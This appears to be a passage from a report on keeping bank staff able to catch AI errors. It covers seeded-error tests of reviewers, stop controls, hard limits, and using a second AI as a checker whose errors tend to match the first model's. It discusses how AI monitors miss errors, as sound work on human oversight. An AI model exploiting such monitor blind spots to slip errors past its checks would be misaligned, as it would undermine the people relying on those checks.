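Laboratory experiments suggest that planting known targets can improve detection, but only of the kind of target planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, extra trials with known targets raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly more false alarms. In another, students searched for two letters but the extra trials contained only one of them, and detection of the other did not improve. If a bank plants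 only wrong totals, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong totals but not other errors.

In Chen and Howe's two experiments, extra targets seem to have made people more willing to report a target, whether or not there was one. People detected more targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing advantage over having two people read every image. This is another reason to count how often reviewers reject correct work.

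#### How many seeded errors a bank needs

Suppose a reviewer finds 35 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The reviewer could be catching about four in five errors or only slightly more than half.

The bank would need about 160 seeded errors in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55% in the share a reviewer catches, at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who reads 2,000 files a year, with seeded errors in 3% of them, would see 60 a year. Each period would therefore last more than two and a half years, and the bank would probably have replaced the AI by then.

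Larger declines are much easier to detect. If a reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, as the loan officer's did, about 42 seeded errors in each period would be enough to detect the drop. A bank can therefore monitor individual reviewers for a collapse in performance, even if it cannot detect a gradual decline.

To detect a gradual decline in reviewers' ability to catch errors, a firm can pool results across a team. Eight reviewers who each see 20 seeded errors in six months provide 160 results. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends aggregating airport data to get a large enough sample.

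The team average can hide a decline in one reviewer, though. If one of the eight reviewers' catch rates fell from 70% to 30% and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only five points, and the bank would need about 1,400 seeded errors in each period to detect that reliably. It should therefore check individual results as well as the average. It should also keep the errors about equally difficult across periods, since harder errors would lower the catch rate even if nobody's skill had changed.

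Airports also need many false threats to score each screener reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took an average of 214 false threats per screener. Few banks could test a loan officer that many times in six months.

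#### Realistic errors, kept away from customers

The airport screeners judged 34% of the false-threat images unrealistic. Some showed a gun in plain view on a tray, where a smuggler would not leave it. Screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the false ones, so a reviewer who finds 90% of planted errors will probably find less than 90% of the AI's own errors.

To test reviewers with realistic errors, a bank can collect mistakes its AI has made and change the names and amounts. It should include omissions, such as a memo that leaves out a guarantee the borrower gave to another company. It should also stop using errors that almost everyone finds, since they no longer help distinguish good reviewers from weak ones.

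A seeded error must never reach a customer or a market. The safest method is to put it in a copy of a file, where it cannot trigger a payment, letter or order. If the bank uses a live file, it should hold the decision until the system has revealed the error and restored the true figures. The reviewer should then check the whole file again, because Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false threat.

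Someone has to write and update the planted errors, and reviewers spend time on test files that bring in no revenue. The results are useless if nobody collects them. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), charted the share of airports that did not report results from their threat image tests of screeners between 2009 and 2014.

Reviewers who are paid bonuses for finding seeded errors may learn to tell which errors are seeded. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but caution that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

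### Less to review, with conflicts ranked

If reviewers are overloaded, as the busy analysts in the FactSet study may have been, a firm can give them fewer files or shorter sessions. It can also list conflicts in the evidence for them, starting with the most serious. For a credit memo, the list might start with the borrower's bank statements showing half the sales the AI reported and end with a misspelt director's name.

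Some evidence supports shorter review sessions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. A credit file takes longer to read than an X-ray image, so a bank should not copy the ten-minute figure, but it could check whether its own reviewers find fewer deliberately planted errors late in the day.

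Making the AI's output quicker to check should also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people, in which the AI's explanations reduced overreliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from each figure in a memo to the exact line in the accounts would probably be more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

Showing people more signals is not enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that divided an AI's advice into separate parts, which could conflict. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The more detailed displays did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment did not test ranking the conflicts by seriousness, so the case for ranking rests mostly on common sense.

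The wording of an AI's output may also affect whether people catch its errors. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. A biased AI's recommendations made them choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only described the situation in a flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. A credit system could similarly write "reported sales are twice the bank deposits" instead of "approve with caution". However, the experiment tested biased advice, not errors of fact.

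A firm could also hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Whenever the model's prediction was inaccurate, they saw a message that the model deferred to them. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led the clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, while a bank's system would have to estimate this.

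The main cost of lighter workloads is staff. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on a file instead of 10, the bank needs 50% more reviewers. Filtering files is cheaper, but reviewers won't see any errors the filter misses.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by combining the flags with ordinary review. If the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, 21 and 27 jurisdictions did. This is only a simulation, but a bank that ranks its files could protect itself similarly by having people review a random sample of the unflagged ones.

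### Hard blocks, stop controls and a second AI

Software can catch some errors without human judgement. It can reject a credit memo if the debt figure does not match the borrower's balance sheet, or refuse an order above a set size, a limit Citigroup lacked. These automatic blocks work as well at the end of a long shift as at the start, and they don't depend on anyone staying in practice.

A block only stops errors that somebody foresaw and could express as a rule. A limit on loan size will not detect a forged invoice. Blocks also delay legitimate business, and a trader tired of waiting may split a large order into several small ones to stay under the limit. The firm should review how often each block stops a legitimate transaction, or staff will press for looser limits.

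For less predictable errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification before an AI agent takes a consequential step. A bank might let an agent draft a loan agreement but not send it. Reviewers also need a control that stops the system when something looks wrong, and permission to use it before they can explain the problem. Someone whose bonus depends on the transaction may hesitate to stop it, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people overseeing AI should not benefit from approving its output.

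A second AI can look for errors that fixed rules cannot describe. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 100 errors that the researcher had planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The weakest found 30, and all 11 together found 93. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and newer models would probably find more.

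Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The best system also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and that many on every loan file would add a new workload problem for a loan officer. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were justified.

### Could machines do the checking instead?

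Keeping people skilled takes time and money, and a firm might reasonably ask whether it is worth it. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that companies have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. Checking an AI's work may be becoming one of those skills.

A second AI can read every file for less than a dollar, while a risk officer reads only a sample. It also checks the last file as thoroughly as the first. People are not very good at catching AI errors, since the doctors in the skin disease experiment corrected only about a third of the AI's errors and changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. Instead of paying for unassisted days and second reviewers, a bank could spend the money on better data, more AI checkers and tighter limits. If that removed more errors, insisting on human skill would leave the bank's customers worse off.

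#### Errors that models share

This argument depends on the checker noticing what the original AI got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

Suppose two such models each make errors in 80 of 1,000 cases. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong in about six cases, so the second would catch about 74 of the first model's 80 errors. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both would be wrong in about 48 cases, and the second model would catch only 32 of the 80, or 40%, despite being 92% accurate overall.

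Buying a model from a different supplier may not help much in catching errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built the models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

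A different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The paper notes that disagreement among the human raters could explain some of the correlation, since a model may look wrong when the right answer is debatable.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

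People, like machines, can make the same errors as one another. Chen and Howe mention research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. So the fact that machines share errors does not prove that a person is a better checker than a machine. The bank has to find out what people catch after the machines have finished.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing AI seed flaws across the work of their AI agents and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose a bank does this with 200 errors and its AI checkers find 180. If human reviewers find eight of the remaining 20, 12 errors (6%) get through, compared with 20 (10%) without the reviewers. If the reviewers find only one, the bank could probably end that review and lose little. But 20 errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the bank should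 keep collecting errors that its AI checkers miss.

#### Limits and emergencies

Even if machines did all the checking, people would still have to decide what to check for. A machine can check whether a company's debt exceeds a limit of four times its earnings. But whether the limit should be three times in a recession, and whether leases should count as debt, depends partly on how much the bank is willing to lose. An AI could recommend an answer, but the people who accept it need to know enough about lending to understand what they are agreeing to.

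A few dozen people could do this for a whole bank, so the bank doesn't need to keep thousands of reviewers in practice for this purpose. But without that practice, those few would be harder to train, since bankers have so far learned such judgement by working on files.

Some errors would also get past both the AI and its checker. Suppose both misread a new accounting rule and the bank approves 3,000 loans before a customer complains. Stopping the system takes authority more than skill, but someone then has to work out which loans are affected and what the right decisions would have been, without relying on either machine. A lender could suspend new loans for a week while it hired consultants, as AccComp did, but a trading firm with billions in unwanted shares could not wait.

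Penttinen considers the loss of essential expertise a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough. That seems a sensible test. A bank can let most of its staff forget how to recompute a debt ratio if software checks the ratios and the bank has measured how accurately it does this. The bank should be much slower to remove the last people who can judge a borrower without AI, because they set the limits and fix what goes wrong.

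### Which designs suit which jobs

| Job | Main design | Useful addition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity analyst | Independent first judgement | Fewer companies to cover | Accuracy of forecasts recorded before seeing the AI's |
| Credit reviewer | Seeded errors | Regular files without AI | Catch rate, and correct files wrongly rejected |
| Trading-risk officer | Hard blocks and a stop control | Drills with replayed market data | Time from the first alert to the stop |
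| Model validator | Regular work without AI | Seeded errors and a second AI | Errors that get past both the validator and the second AI |

An equity analyst who records an earnings forecast before opening the AI's can compare both with the company's results a few months later. This works only if the workload is manageable, because an analyst with six forecasts due by the evening will just enter a guess. Software should check the published figures against the company's accounts, because the work is dull and people do it badly.

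Loan repayments arrive too slowly to show whether a credit reviewer is getting worse at catching AI errors, so the best available measure is the share of deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches. These should mostly be factual mistakes and omissions, for which the bank knows the right answer. The extra cost of having someone assess a loan before seeing the AI's assessment is easier to justify for large loans.

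A trading-risk officer may have only seconds to react, so automatic limits have to catch most errors. The officer still has to recognise problems that no limit covers, and should use a simulator to practise stopping the system. Orders seeded with errors should also stay in the simulator, since one that entered the live system could reach the market.

Model validators decide whether a firm's limits and AI checkers are good enough for everyone else to rely on. Firms employ relatively few validators, so they can give each one plenty of practice without AI. Once a year, a validator could build a simple credit model by hand and investigate the loans where its predictions differ most from those of the bank's AI. Validators who use one AI to test another should first measure how many errors the two share, even if the AIs come from different suppliers.
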